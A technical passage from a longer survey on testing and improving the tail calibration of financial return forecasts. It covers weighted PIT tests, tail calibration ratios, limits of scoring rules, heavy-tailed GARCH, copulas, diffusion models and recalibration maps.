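the total weight of all the levels whose quantiles the return fell below. Putting all the weight on the 1% level gives the exceedance count. If the forecast is right, the mean and variance of W follow from the weights alone, and the average of W over N days, minus its expected value and divided by its standard error, is approximately standard normal.

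Spreading the weight more widely does not always help. The table shows how often different tests rejected a normal forecast at the 5% level in the simulations. Returns followed a t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same variance as the forecast, and each test covered 750 days.

| Test | Levels from 0.5% to 1.5% | Levels from 0.5% to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Exceedances at the 1% level only | 33.9% | 33.9% |
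| Equal weights | 33.8% | 6.4% |
| Rising and falling weights, tested jointly | 40.0% | 45.1% |
| Score test based on Berkowitz's normal model | 44.7% | 57.5% |

With equal weights, the test has almost no power over the wider range. The normal forecast assigns too little probability to very large losses and too much to moderately large ones, and the two errors nearly cancel in the average. The same happens with four degrees of freedom, where the average of W over 750 days shifts by only 0.2 standard errors, compared with 1.4 for the exceedance count. Testing two sets of weights jointly avoids the problem because the errors cannot cancel in both.

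Gordy and McNeil then applied the tests to PIT values that US banks had reported for ten equity and currency portfolios from 2014 to 2016. Three portfolios failed every version of the test at the 1% level, and one passed every version. The result for the other six depended on the weights. Gordy and McNeil argue that users should choose the weights according to which losses matter to them rather than to maximise power, and warn that one or two days can decide the result when most of the weight is on very extreme levels. The portfolio that passed every version still had a flaw, because its extreme PIT values were clustered. For the exceedance count, the regression on |2u − 1|⁴ rejected its forecasts at the 1% level, but the regression on past exceedances did not.

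### Tail calibration

All the tests so far use PIT values, so their thresholds move with the forecast. In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen and colleagues start instead from a threshold in the units of the outcome, such as a loss of 5%, and check two things separately. Write Pᵢ(L > t) for the forecast probability on day i that the loss L exceeds t. The occurrence ratio is

(number of days with a loss above t) / Σᵢ Pᵢ(L > t).

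A ratio above 1 means that large losses came more often than forecast. For each day with a loss ℓᵢ above t, the excess PIT value is

zᵢ = 1 − Pᵢ(L > ℓᵢ)/Pᵢ(L > t).

The value zᵢ is the forecast probability that a loss already known to exceed t would be no larger than ℓᵢ. The severity ratio at u is the share of days with losses above t on which zᵢ ≤ u, and it should equal u. If it is below u, the losses were larger than forecast. A forecast is probabilistically tail calibrated if, as t rises towards the largest possible loss, the occurrence ratio approaches 1 and the severity ratio approaches u for every u between 0 and 1.

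The normal forecast of Student-t returns with four degrees of freedom passes the occurrence check but fails the check on excess PIT values when the threshold t is 1.96 standard deviations. The forecast gives losses beyond the threshold a probability of 2.5%, and they occur on 2.51% of days, so the occurrence ratio is almost exactly 1. But 33% of the excess PIT values are above 0.9, instead of 10%. A five-year test would have about 32 losses beyond the threshold, as forecast, but about ten of them would be beyond the forecast's 0.25% quantile, instead of three. At higher thresholds the forecast fails the occurrence check too, because the ratio is 1.5 at the forecast's 1% quantile and 6 at its 0.1% quantile.

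Allen and colleagues give an example of a forecast that passes the occurrence check at every threshold. Each day's loss follows an exponential distribution whose rate is drawn at random, so some days are much riskier than others. The forecaster also issues an exponential distribution, but with a rate drawn independently from the same distribution. On average over many days, the forecast probability of a loss above t is exactly right. However, large losses occur mostly on risky days, and the forecast doesn't identify those days. If the rates have a mean of 1 and a variance of ¼, losses above the 99th percentile exceed it on average by 3.2 times as much as forecast, and 47% of the excess PIT values are above 0.9. A stock model that correctly predicts how often volatility is high, but not when, would fail in the same way.

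A forecast fails in the opposite way if it gives every loss above some level twice its true probability. Its occurrence ratio is then 0.5, but its severity ratio is perfect because the doubling cancels in zᵢ.

Allen and colleagues also allow the threshold to vary from day to day. If the threshold is the forecast's 1% quantile, the occurrence ratio becomes the number of exceedances divided by the expected number, as in Kupiec's test. The severity check is whether the PIT values below 0.01 are evenly spread between 0 and 0.01. A fixed threshold is a useful complement for stocks because most losses above 5% fall in turbulent months, and the forecast has to raise the probability of such losses in advance.

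A forecast can be tail calibrated over the whole test and still be wrong in every market regime. For example, a forecast that issues the long-run distribution every day has the right tail on average. Sorting the days into groups by information available beforehand, and computing the ratios in each group, can detect this. Tail calibration is defined by a limit that no test period reaches, so the threshold has to be high enough to represent the tail but low enough to leave enough losses above it. With one portfolio and five years of data, even the 2.5% level leaves only about 31 losses.

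### Why average scores do not settle tail quality

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that the simpler method of choosing the forecast with the lowest average proper score cannot reliably distinguish one kind of tail from another. For any tail, however heavy, some forecast has that tail and an expected score as close as one likes to that of the true distribution.

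The proof mixes a little of a heavy-tailed distribution into the truth. Let S(F, G) be the expected penalty of forecast F when returns follow G, and suppose that it is always finite. Let H have a heavier tail than the true distribution G, and let M = (1 − λ)G + λH. Expected penalties are averages over the outcomes, so S(M, M) = (1 − λ)S(M, G) + λS(M, H). Because the score is proper, S(M, M) ≤ S(G, M) and S(H, H) ≤ S(M, H). Putting these together gives

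S(M, G) − S(G, G) ≤ [λ/(1 − λ)] × [S(G, H) − S(H, H)].

The right-hand side goes to zero as λ does. But for any λ above zero, H determines the far tail of M, because G's contribution there becomes negligible.

Suppose returns are normal, and a forecast gives 99.9% weight to the true distribution and 0.1% to a normal distribution with ten times the volatility. The forecast probability of a loss of more than five standard deviations is then about a thousand times too high. Yet the forecast density is never less than 99.9% of the true density, so its expected log score is at most 0.001 worse. Its average CRPS is worse by about two millionths of a standard deviation, compared with a total of 0.56 standard deviations.

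The opposite mistake is more worrying in practice. If one day in a thousand has ten times the usual volatility and the forecast doesn't allow for such days, the CRPS worsens by the same two millionths. The expected log score worsens by about 0.04, which is substantial, but almost all of that comes from the high-volatility days, and a five-year test contains only one or two of them.

Using several scores at once does not help. For any finite number of scores, a small enough λ makes all the differences negligible, and Allen and colleagues extend the negative result to whole classes of scores.

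The theorem concerns properties of the far tail, such as how fast the probability of a loss falls as the loss grows. Scores can still compare forecasts of a given quantile, or of VaR and expected shortfall together, and Brehmer and Strokorb point out that these are often what users need. Scores can also focus on a region of returns if the region is fixed in advance. Averaging the log score only over days with bad returns would favor a forecaster who predicted a crash every day.

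The censored likelihood score avoids this by using all days. For returns below a threshold q, the penalty is −ln f(y), where f is the forecast density. For all other returns it is −ln(1 − F(q)), so the forecast's shape above q does not matter. The weighted CRPS multiplies the squared gap in the CRPS by a weight w(x):

∫ w(x)(F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

Setting w(x) to 1 below q and to 0 above it restricts the score to large losses.

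The censored likelihood score is much more sensitive than the weighted CRPS to errors in the tail. For the normal forecast of t-distributed returns with four degrees of freedom, the ordinary log score is on average 0.084 worse than for the true distribution. With the threshold q at the forecast's 5% quantile, the censored likelihood score is 0.029 worse, so about a third of the deficit comes from the left tail. The weighted CRPS for the same region is only 0.00005 standard deviations worse, or 0.2% of its level. The censored score is the better choice here, although a few extreme days can dominate its average.

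### Splitting a score into miscalibration and discrimination

A low score for a quantile forecast can reflect good calibration or a forecast that rises and falls with the risk. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, separate the two and test each for significance. For a quantile forecast x at level α and a return y, they use the check loss, (1{y ≤ x} − α)(x − y), because the true quantile minimises its expectation.

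The method compares three average scores. The first, S, is that of the original forecasts. The second, S_C, is the score after the best linear correction a + bx, which one estimates by quantile regression on the test data. The third, S_R, belongs to a constant forecast, the α-quantile of all returns in the test. Then

S = (S − S_C) − (S_R − S_C) + S_R.

The first bracket is miscalibration, the improvement from correcting the forecasts. The second is discrimination, the advantage of the corrected forecasts over a constant. Neither bracket can be negative, because the linear correction could leave the forecast unchanged or turn it into the constant. The last term is the same for every model.

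Dimitriadis and Puke derived the joint distribution of these components for two competing forecasts in large samples, which lets researchers test whether two models are equally miscalibrated or discriminate equally well. The tests need special treatment when a component may be zero, because its estimate is then no longer normally distributed, and this tends to make them conservative. Even so, if two forecasts differ in only one component, testing that component can detect the difference more often than testing the total score.

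They applied the method to 1% quantile forecasts from three models for S&P 500 futures on 3,617 days from 2008 to 2021. Historical simulation takes the 1% quantile of the past 250 returns. GARCH uses daily returns, and the heterogeneous autoregressive (HAR) model uses price movements within the day. GARCH and HAR both assume normally distributed shocks.

| Forecast | Days below the 1% quantile | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Score (lower is better) |
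|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 1.3% | 0.077 | 0.543 | 5.114 |
| GARCH | 1.8% | 0.148 | 1.638 | 4.089 |
| HAR | 2.3% | 0.270 | 1.831 | 4.018 |

Kupiec's test rejects GARCH and HAR but not historical simulation, even though historical simulation has by far the worst score. The quantile from historical simulation hardly moves when a crisis begins. Only the dynamic quantile test, with a p-value of 0.002, clearly shows that the method's exceedances are predictable. Even after the best linear correction, historical simulation would score 5.04, much worse than the uncorrected HAR forecasts. Dimitriadis and Puke conclude that rules based on backtests alone can give banks a reason to prefer the less informative model.

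The decomposition applies to one quantile at a time, so it cannot show whether losses beyond the VaR are as large as forecast. Its miscalibration term also measures only errors that a linear function of the forecast can correct. Exceedances can still cluster when this term is zero, unless the regression includes past exceedances.

### An order of checks for one model

Someone testing a model of 500 stocks could run hundreds of these tests. Eight independent tests at the 5% level will reject a correct model at least once 34% of the time, so it is best to choose the decisive tests before looking at the results.

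The first step is to plot the PIT values for all stock-days together, for groups of stocks and for the equal-weighted portfolio. A Q–Q plot shows whether the forecast volatility is wrong overall. This check comes before interpreting the tails because a volatility forecast that is too low causes extra exceedances even if the shape of the forecast distribution is right.

The next test counts exceedances separately for losses and gains, because a forecast with too little probability on the left and too much on the right can have the correct total. The count of large gains matters to short sellers. One should then split the days by a measure of volatility known the evening before, such as the past month's volatility. In the earlier example, volatility alternates between 1% and 2% and the forecaster always issues the long-run distribution. Returns fall below its 5% quantile on 5% of all days,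 but on 9.6% of volatile days and 0.4% of calm ones. The 5% level is more useful here than the 1% level, because at 1% one would expect only about four exceedances in a third of a five-year test.

If the counts are about right, the occurrence and severity ratios show whether the forecasts also get the largest losses about right. For single stocks, one can pool the excess PIT values and estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole days. For the portfolio, a threshold near the 2.5% quantile is about as extreme as five years of data allow.

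The last step is to repeat the counts and ratios for other portfolios with weights fixed in advance, such as a portfolio that is long one sector and short another. If the single stocks pass and these portfolios fail, the error is in how the model combines the stocks, and making each stock's tail heavier would not correct it.

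## Models with heavier tails and shared shocks

Several methods produce forecasts for a single return series that pass most tail tests. Getting the tails right for a portfolio of 500 stocks is harder, because the model has to include at least one shock that the stocks share.

### GARCH with heavy-tailed shocks

A GARCH model forecasts tomorrow's return as μ + σZ, where μ is the forecast mean, σ the forecast volatility and Z a shock with a variance of 1. Since the model fixes σ the evening before, the one-day forecast has the same shape as Z. If Z follows a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, rescaled to a variance of 1, its 1% quantile is −2.61, compared with −2.33 for a normal shock. Its 5% quantile is closer to zero than the normal shock's, at −1.56 compared with −1.64. The modeller estimates the degrees of freedom and the GARCH parameters together from past returns.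 A skewed t distribution adds a parameter that lets one tail be longer than the other.

Such a model keeps a portfolio's heavy tail when fitted directly to the portfolio's past returns, because it doesn't add up individual stocks. The GARCH forecasts with portfolio errors of 0.005 and 0.006 in the S&P 500 test periods came from models fitted this way.

The symmetric t distribution also has equally heavy tails on both sides. In *Estimation of Tail-Related Risk Measures for Heteroscedastic Financial Time Series*, McNeil and Frey (1999) fitted this distribution to 1,000 days of S&P returns and found that it understated large losses and overstated large gains.

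### Filtered historical simulation

Filtered historical simulation reuses past shocks instead of choosing a distribution for Z. Barone-Adesi, Giannopoulos and Vosper (1999), in *VaR Without Correlations for Portfolios of Derivative Securities*, fit a GARCH model to each asset and divide each day's unexpected return by that day's volatility to get standardised residuals. They then multiply these residuals by today's volatility forecast to produce scenarios for tomorrow.

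In their example, German government bond futures had a residual of −1.16 on January 13, 1994. Multiplying it by the volatility forecast for February 22, 1996, which was 0.59% a day, gives a simulated shock of −0.68%. British government bond futures had a residual of −1.13 on the same date and a volatility forecast of 0.61%, which gives −0.69%. Both shocks go into the same scenario because their residuals come from the same date. For longer horizons, the simulated return enters the GARCH equation for the next day's volatility, and the simulation draws another date.

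Using the same date for all assets preserves the portfolio's heavy tail. If every stock once fell by four standard deviations on the same day, then in one scenario every stock falls by four of today's standard deviations. Drawing a separate date for each stock would remove all correlation between them.

The method cannot produce a one-day shock larger than the worst past residual times today's volatility. With 500 past days, the 1% value at risk depends on about five of them, and there is no basis for a 0.1% value at risk. Pritsker (2001), in *The Hidden Dangers of Historical Simulation*, judged that two years of daily data may contain too few extremes even for a 1% value at risk over ten days. Pritsker also noted that the method does not adjust for changes in correlation, so the scenarios understate an equal-weighted portfolio's volatility after correlations have risen. In a point-in-time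 universe, a stock listed last month has no residuals for earlier dates, so the modeller has to borrow them from similar stocks.

Rescaling by volatility also assumes that the extreme quantiles are a fixed multiple of volatility. Gurrola-Perez and Murphy (2015), in *Filtered historical simulation Value-at-Risk models and their competitors*, question this because a tail can lengthen while the centre of the distribution stays the same. They also show that rescaling can itself distort the distribution's shape. With a volatility estimate that puts most weight on recent weeks, it raised the excess kurtosis of returns on crude oil futures from 3.6 to 7.4. Even for simulated normal returns, the resulting 1% value at risk averaged less than the correct 2.33 standard deviations.

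The choice of GARCH equation matters more than the distribution assumed when fitting it. *Value-at-Risk forecasting ability of filtered historical simulation for non-Normal GARCH returns* reports that an asymmetric equation made exceedances much closer to independent, while the assumed distribution made no difference. *Using quantile time series and historical simulation to forecast financial risk* (2025) divides past returns by a forecast quantile instead of forecast volatility, so the tail can widen even if volatility doesn't change. The method still assumes a constant relationship between the value at risk and the expected shortfall.

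### A Pareto tail for the residuals

McNeil and Frey go beyond the worst past residual by fitting a curve to the largest ones. They first fit a GARCH model to the last n days and compute the standardised residuals, counting losses as positive. They then choose a threshold u that k of the n residuals exceed. A theorem of extreme value theory says that, for nearly all common distributions, the excesses over a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. Its scale parameter β sets the typical size of an excess, and its shape parameter ξ sets how heavy the tail is. A positive ξ means a tail like that of Student's t with 1/ξ degrees of freedom, and ξ = 0 means a thinner tail, like the normal. For levels q above 1 − k/n, the q-quantile of the residuals is

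z_q = u + (β/ξ) × { [(1 − q)/(k/n)]^(−ξ) − 1 }.

For 1,000 days of S&P returns that included the crash of October 1987, McNeil and Frey set k to 100 and estimated u = 1.215, β = 0.568 and ξ = 0.224. At the 99% level, (1 − q)/(k/n) is 0.01/0.1 = 0.1, and 0.1^(−0.224) is 1.675. Therefore

z₀.₉₉ = 1.215 + (0.568/0.224) × 0.675 = 2.93.

If tomorrow's forecast has a mean of zero and a volatility of 1%, the heavy-tailed formula gives a 1% value at risk of 2.93%, compared with 2.33% for normal shocks. The average loss beyond the value at risk is 4.2%, compared with 2.7%. At the 95% level, both give 1.64%, so a test at that level alone could not distinguish them.

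The estimates rest on only 100 residuals, and the standard error of ξ is 0.122, more than half of the estimate. If β is held fixed, moving ξ by one standard error changes the 1% value at risk from 2.93% to 2.7% or 3.2%, and the 0.1% value at risk from 5.8% to 4.6% or 7.7%. A lower threshold would give more data, but the Pareto distribution would fit them less well. In simulations with 1,000 returns from a t distribution with four degrees of freedom, McNeil and Frey found that the estimate of the 99% quantile was most accurate with k near 100 and changed little for nearby values. Kaibuchi, Kawasaki and Stupfler (2021), in *GARCH-UGH*, propose a correction for the bias that a finite threshold causes.

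A rolling window lets the parameters follow changes in the market, but it also makes them jump when the market has not changed. When a crash drops out of the 1,000-day window, ξ can fall sharply even though the risk of another crash is no lower than it was the day before. A longer window reduces this effect but relies on older and possibly less relevant data.

McNeil and Frey tested the method on the S&P index, the German DAX index, BMW shares, the dollar–pound exchange rate and gold, re-estimating it every day. The table adds up the exceedances for all five series, which together cover 24,393 days.

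| Method | Beyond the 5% value at risk | Beyond 1% | Beyond 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1,220 | 244 | 122 |
| GARCH, normal shocks | 1,123 | 363 | 238 |
| GARCH, Student's t shocks | 1,256 | 260 | 136 |
| GARCH, Pareto tail | 1,191 | 236 | 135 |
| Pareto tail without GARCH | 1,206 | 260 | 149 |

GARCH with normal shocks failed 11 of the 15 tests of individual series and levels. The Pareto tail without GARCH failed three, and its exceedances clustered because it reacted too slowly to changes in volatility. GARCH with Student's t and GARCH with a Pareto tail passed all 15. GARCH with a Pareto tail more often had the number of exceedances closest to the expected number, but its improvement over Student's t was small compared with its improvement over normal shocks. A separate test found that it understated the average loss beyond the value at risk in four of 15 cases.

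Like GARCH, the method keeps a portfolio's heavy tail when applied to the portfolio's own returns. Applying it to each stock requires a separate model of the dependence between stocks.

### One shock for every stock

The simplest joint forecast with heavy tails multiplies all the stocks' returns by the same random number. Let x be a vector of normal returns with the covariances of a factor model, and let v be a positive random number drawn once a day. The joint forecast is

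r = μ + √v × x.

If v follows an inverse gamma distribution with the right parameters, r has a multivariate Student's t distribution with ν degrees of freedom. Because all the stocks share v, the return of every portfolio, including a long-short one, also has a t distribution with the same ν. For the earlier equal-weighted portfolio with a volatility of 1.1%, the 0.1% value at risk is 5.0% with five degrees of freedom, compared with 3.4% under a normal forecast with the same covariances.

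The drawback is that the model gives stocks no large shocks of their own. Once v is drawn, all 500 stock-specific returns are normally distributed, so the largest should be only about 3.2 times the day's typical size. A 20% loss after a profit warning on an otherwise quiet day is practically impossible under this model.

A better design gives the factors one shared shock and each stock's noise a separate one. Suppose a model has 64 equally important factors. Instead of giving each factor its own t distribution, as NeuralFactors does, the modeller makes all 64 normal and multiplies them by the same random √v. The covariances stay the same, but all the factors can now be unusually volatile on the same day.

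Time-varying factor volatility cannot replace this shared shock. Fitting a GARCH equation to each factor's past returns and combining the daily variance forecasts with the stocks' sensitivities widens the portfolio forecast in turbulent markets. But if the factors and noise have normal shocks, the forecast for tomorrow's portfolio return is still normal, because GARCH calculates tomorrow's variances from returns already known today. McNeil and Frey point out that the heavy tails GARCH creates by mixing calm and volatile days matter only for horizons longer than one day. For a one-day forecast, the factors need a heavy-tailed shock as well as changing volatility, and they must share that shock unless one factor dominates the portfolio.

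### Copulas

A copula is a joint distribution of PIT values. It lets a modeller forecast each stock with the univariate model that works best for it, then add the dependence between stocks. The model draws 500 dependent values between 0 and 1, and each stock's quantile function turns its value into a return. The choice of copula therefore affects the portfolio forecast but not the single-stock forecasts.

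A normal copula draws the dependent values from correlated normal variables. Extreme losses then rarely coincide, so the heavy tails largely average out. A t copula draws the dependent values from a multivariate t distribution, which includes a shock shared by all the stocks. The table compares the two copulas to both factor designs for 500 stocks with a correlation of 0.3. Every t distribution has five degrees of freedom, and the last column is in standard deviations of the portfolio's return.

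| Joint forecast | Excess kurtosis, single stock | Excess kurtosis, portfolio | Portfolio's 0.1% value at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything normal | 0 | 0 | 3.1 |
| t forecast for each stock, normal copula | 6 | 0.7 | 3.6 |
| t forecast for each stock, t copula | 6 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 64 independent t factors, t noise | 2.9 | 0.09 | 3.2 |
| 64 normal factors with one shared shock, t noise | 3.5 | 5.9 | 4.6 |

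If the t copula is right, a modeller who uses the normal copula underestimates the portfolio's 0.1% value at risk by more than a fifth.

The t copula cannot make joint falls more common than joint rises. Gubbels and Lucas (2026), in *Spectral Dynamics and Regularization for High-Dimensional Copulas*, use a skewed version, which draws

y = vγ + √v × x,

and converts y into values between 0 and 1. The shock v is again common to all stocks, and γ contains one skewness parameter per stock. If these parameters are negative, a large v increases the size of all moves and also pushes all the stocks down. Far enough into the tail, the push dominates, so an extreme fall in one stock almost guarantees extreme falls in the others. That may be too strong for stocks with little in common.

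Gubbels and Lucas also let the dependence change over time. They split the correlation matrix of x into principal components and update the strength of the most important ones each day, giving less weight to extreme observations. A correction called shrinkage reduces the bias that comes from estimating so many correlations at once. For 100 stocks from ten countries and ten industries, the model outperformed copulas that sort stocks into clusters. The first component grew much stronger during market stress, which reduced the benefit of diversification. However, the directions of the components stay fixed, so the model would adapt poorly if a new influence began to move a different group of stocks together.

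### Diffusion models

*Probabilistic Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Diffusion Copulas* (Huk, Wang and Bresar, 2026) combines separate forecasts for each asset with a diffusion model, which learns to generate data by reversing a process that gradually turns data into random noise. For each asset, a neural network takes the last 14 returns and outputs a mixture of normal, Laplace and Student's t distributions. The diffusion model then learns the copula from the PIT values. The copula does not depend on recent returns, so the modelled dependence between assets is the same in calm and turbulent markets.

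They tested the copula model on ten-minute returns of nine cryptocurrencies from the first nine months of 2022, against two diffusion models, CSDI and TMDM, that learn all the assets' returns together. The copula model's PIT values were close to uniform for all nine assets. The other two models had too many PIT values near 0 and 1, and their Q–Q plots also indicated that their forecasts' tails were too thin. Part of this difference may come from the number of simulations. CSDI and TMDM used 100 draws per forecast, so even perfect forecasts would have about 1% of returns below all the draws and another 1% above them.

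The scores are less favourable than the plots.

| Model | CRPS, all times | CRPS, joint extremes | Share of rises above 0.5% predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion copula | 0.00176 | 0.00322 | 2.5% |
| CSDI | 0.00164 | 0.00361 | 1.6% |
| TMDM | 0.00166 | 0.00372 | 0.4% |

Huk and colleagues' model has the worst average CRPS of the three, about 7% above the best, although they describe it as a close second. It does best when more than two assets have extreme returns at once, but choosing those times by their outcomes favours wide forecasts. The last column measures how often a single-number forecast exceeded 0.5% when the actual return did, which has little to do with calibration.

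The copula model also gives simultaneous extremes in four or more assets a much higher probability than the other models do. That is an improvement only if the probability matches how often such moves occur, and the study reports no occurrence ratio. It also reports no PIT values for a portfolio, which would have tested the marginal forecasts and the copula together. The results may not carry over to 500 stocks. Nine months of ten-minute data give about 39,000 observations for nine assets, whereas *Synthetic Data for Portfolios* notes that 30 years of daily stock returns give about 7,500. That paper also shows that generating more data from a trained model cannot make up for a small original sample, because the generated data repeat the model's errors.

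In *Diffusion Factor Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) designed a diffusion model to cope with this shortage of data. It assumes that a few unknown factors drive most of the returns, which reduces what the network has to learn. In a simulation with 2,048 assets and 16 factors, they generated new returns from the trained model and used them to estimate the factors' variances. With 512 days of training data, the average error was 14.4%, compared with 16.0% when they used the training data directly. With 8,192 days, the advantage disappeared.

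They then trained the model on daily returns of 512 large US stocks and used the generated data to choose portfolios. Before transaction costs, the best version had a ratio of excess return to volatility of 0.98, about twice that of an equal-weighted portfolio. Most of the improvement came from better covariances.

None of these tests examines the tails, and nobody appears to have published one that does. The simulated factors and noise were normal, and the theory assumes factors with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, which excludes Student's t. Chen and colleagues also replaced the lowest 2.5% and highest 2.5% of each stock's training returns with less extreme returns of the same sign. This may help with covariances, but it removes the information needed for a tail forecast. About 3.5% of the original returns would fall below the 1% quantile of a model that reproduced the altered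 returns perfectly. Using the model for value at risk would require training it on the original returns and testing it again.

### Training on the tails

Most of these models are fitted by maximising the likelihood, which gives every day the same weight. Training can instead use a score that emphasises large losses. *Synthetic Data for Portfolios* cites an example by Cont and colleagues (2022), a generative adversarial network whose loss function is based on value at risk and expected shortfall.

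Such training can make the centre of the forecast worse if the model cannot fit both the centre and the tail. Suppose returns follow a t distribution with four degrees of freedom, but the model can only issue normal forecasts. Training on the ordinary log score gives the correct volatility, while training on the censored likelihood score for losses beyond the true 5% quantile gives a volatility about 7% too high.

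| Training score | Days below the 1% quantile | Days below the 0.1% quantile | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log score | 1.5% | 0.60% | 0.13 |
| Censored likelihood score | 1.2% | 0.47% | 0.23 |

The wider forecast is better in the tail, though still not right. Its calibration error is nearly twice as high, so choosing by calibration error would again favour the forecast with the worse tail. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* reports a similar trade-off for UK wind speeds, where changing the training score improved forecasts of extremes but made forecasts of common outcomes somewhat worse.

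The conflict disappears in large samples if the model can represent the true distribution, because the same forecast then optimises both scores. In small samples, the tail-weighted score still gives noisier estimates, because only about 63 of 1,258 daily returns fall below the 5% quantile and the exact size of the others does not affect the score. A model with a separate Pareto tail can use all the returns to estimate volatility and only the extreme ones to estimate the tail, so a heavier tail does not require a wider centre.

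## Recalibrating a forecast

Recalibration uses a model's past errors to correct its probabilities without changing the model itself. If returns fell below the model's 5% quantile on 8% of past days, the correction treats that quantile as the 8% quantile in future forecasts.

To correct every level at once, let G(u) be the share of past PIT values at or below u. If F is the model's CDF for tomorrow's return, the corrected CDF is G(F(y)). As long as future PIT values follow the same distribution as past ones,

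P(G(F(Y)) ≤ p) = P(F(Y) ≤ G⁻¹(p)) = p,

so the corrected forecast has uniform PIT values.

Kuleshov and colleagues recommend estimating G from data outside the model's training set. They pair each PIT value with the share of PIT values at or below it, then fit a curve to the pairs by isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing function with the smallest squared errors. Since the shares already rise with the PIT values, the curve passes through every pair, so the method is equivalent to interpolating the empirical distribution of the PIT values. It lowered the calibration error in 14 of their 16 comparisons (two models on eight datasets). Its guarantee requires plenty of independent data from an unchanging source, and stock returns do not meet that condition.

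The table shows corrections to a normal forecast with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2%, which is 1.2 times the true volatility. The third column is for a history long enough for G to be exact, and the last column uses a simpler map.

| Forecast quantile | Return | Corrected probability | Correction by a beta map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.65% | 0.26% | 0.28% |
| 5% | −3.29% | 2.4% | 2.5% |
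| 8.5% | −2.74% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 20% | −1.68% | 15.6% | 15.6% |

The corrected 5% quantile is −2.74% instead of −3.29%, which is exactly right for the true volatility of 1.67%.

### The beta map

The beta map has only two parameters, a and b:

G(u) = ∫₀ᵘ x^(a−1) (1 − x)^(b−1) dx / B(a, b),

where B(a, b) is the constant that makes G(1) equal to 1. With a = b = 1 the forecast doesn't change. If a and b are equal and above 1, the map raises probabilities above 0.5 and lowers those below it, as *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains, which makes the forecast narrower. Equal values below 1 make it wider, and unequal values shift it up or down. The table uses a = b = 1.36, which matches the variance of the PIT values.

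Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, used the beta map to correct weighted averages of several forecasts, with S&P 500 returns as one of their case studies. Such averages tend to be too wide even if each forecast is calibrated, because differences between the forecasts' means add to the spread.

The map works much less well when the forecast has the wrong shape. The earlier normal forecast of Student's t returns with four degrees of freedom produces too many PIT values in the middle, where a narrower forecast would help, and too many at the extremes, where a wider one would. These errors almost cancel when we fit the beta map by maximum likelihood, so the fit gives a = b = 1.02 and barely changes the forecast. The recalibrated forecast puts the probability of a return below the original 1% quantile at 0.9%, but 1.5% of returns fall below it.

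### What 1,000 days reveal about the 0.1% level

An isotonic map can follow any shape, but only where it has data. Over 1,000 days, a correct forecast has on average 50 PIT values below 0.05, ten below 0.01 and one below 0.001. The standard error of the corrected probability is 14% of its value at the 5% level, 31% at the 1% level and 100% at the 0.1% level. About 37% of such histories have no PIT value below 0.001, and 26% have at least two. Even though the forecast is correct, a map that follows the data exactly would assign the forecast's 0.1% quantile a probability of zero in the first case and at least 0.2% in the second.

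*Probabilistic Calibration by Design for Neural Network Regression* gives a formula for a slightly modified map. With N independent past days, the probability that a return's corrected probability is α or less is ⌈(N + 1)α⌉/(N + 1), where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For N = 1,000 and α = 0.1%, this is 2/1,001, about twice the stated level.

The map has no information below the lowest past PIT value. If it interpolates linearly between zero and that value, the corrected forecast keeps the shape of the original tail in that range. In the Student's t example, the worst of 1,000 returns is typically about five standard deviations below the mean. The corrected forecast would give a fall of more than seven standard deviations a probability of about 6 in a billion, but the true probability is about 1 in 3,400.

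Pooling 500 stocks gives about 500 PIT values below 0.001 over the same 1,000 days. Many come from the same few crashes, but they are a much better basis for correcting the 0.1% level than one stock's history.

### Maps that change over time

A map learned once corrects the average past error, which may differ from the current error. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, by Callum Wu and Jim Griffin, updates the map after every outcome. Each update moves the parameters in the direction that would have most improved the log score of the latest forecast. For a beta map at a = b = 1, it changes a in proportion to 1 + ln u and b in proportion to 1 + ln(1 − u), where u is the latest PIT value. After a large loss with u = 0.01, these terms are −3.6 and 0.99, so a falls and b rises, and the next forecast gives more probability to losses. After an ordinary day with u = 0.5, both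 terms are 0.31, and the next forecast becomes slightly narrower.

Wu and Griffin run five versions of the recalibration map, because they can't know in advance how fast the map should change. Four change at different speeds and one stays fixed. They give more weight to the versions with better recent log scores.

They also replace the beta map with a spline, which divides the range from 0 to 1 into K bins and joins a separate curve in each. The spline can correct a histogram with several peaks, but it has 3K + 1 parameters. Its slope is finite at 0 and 1, where the slope of a beta map can be infinite. In a simulation with forecasts that were too narrow, all the beta maps passed a test of shape that all the spline maps failed, and Wu and Griffin suggest the finite slope as a plausible reason.

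In simulations where the error was constant, the updated maps scored 0.015 to 0.021 per period worse than a fixed map of the same family, because they kept reacting to noise. They beat the fixed map in only one of seven scenarios, in which the forecast alternated between two opposite errors that nearly cancelled on average. Even there, they took many periods to respond to a switch. Another version uses a neural network to adjust the map according to the shape of the current forecast. It responded to one kind of switch in the first period, but it works only if the error can be inferred from the forecast's shape.

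Wu and Griffin also show that recalibration can improve the expected log score by at most the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the PIT values' distribution from the uniform distribution, which is the average log density of the PIT values. For a normal forecast with 1.2 times the true volatility, this limit is 0.030 a day. For the normal forecast of Student's t returns, it is 0.084, but the beta map improves the score by only 0.0002. Recalibration cannot improve a forecast that is already calibrated, and estimation noise can only make such a forecast worse.

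The exchange-rate results fit this limit. Wu and Griffin combined 32 models of monthly returns for nine currencies against the US dollar from 1990 to 2020. The combined forecast was close to calibrated for most currencies. It was worst for the yen, where it passed two of six calibration tests before recalibration and five afterward with every map. However, no map significantly improved the log score for any currency at the 5% level, and the only significant changes were decreases. For example, a fixed spline lowered the score by about 0.04 a month for the Norwegian krone and the Canadian dollar.

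Bayesian predictive synthesis, a second way of combining the models, produced forecasts that were too wide. The updated beta maps significantly improved these forecasts' log scores for the euro, the Swiss franc and the yen, by up to 0.05 a month.

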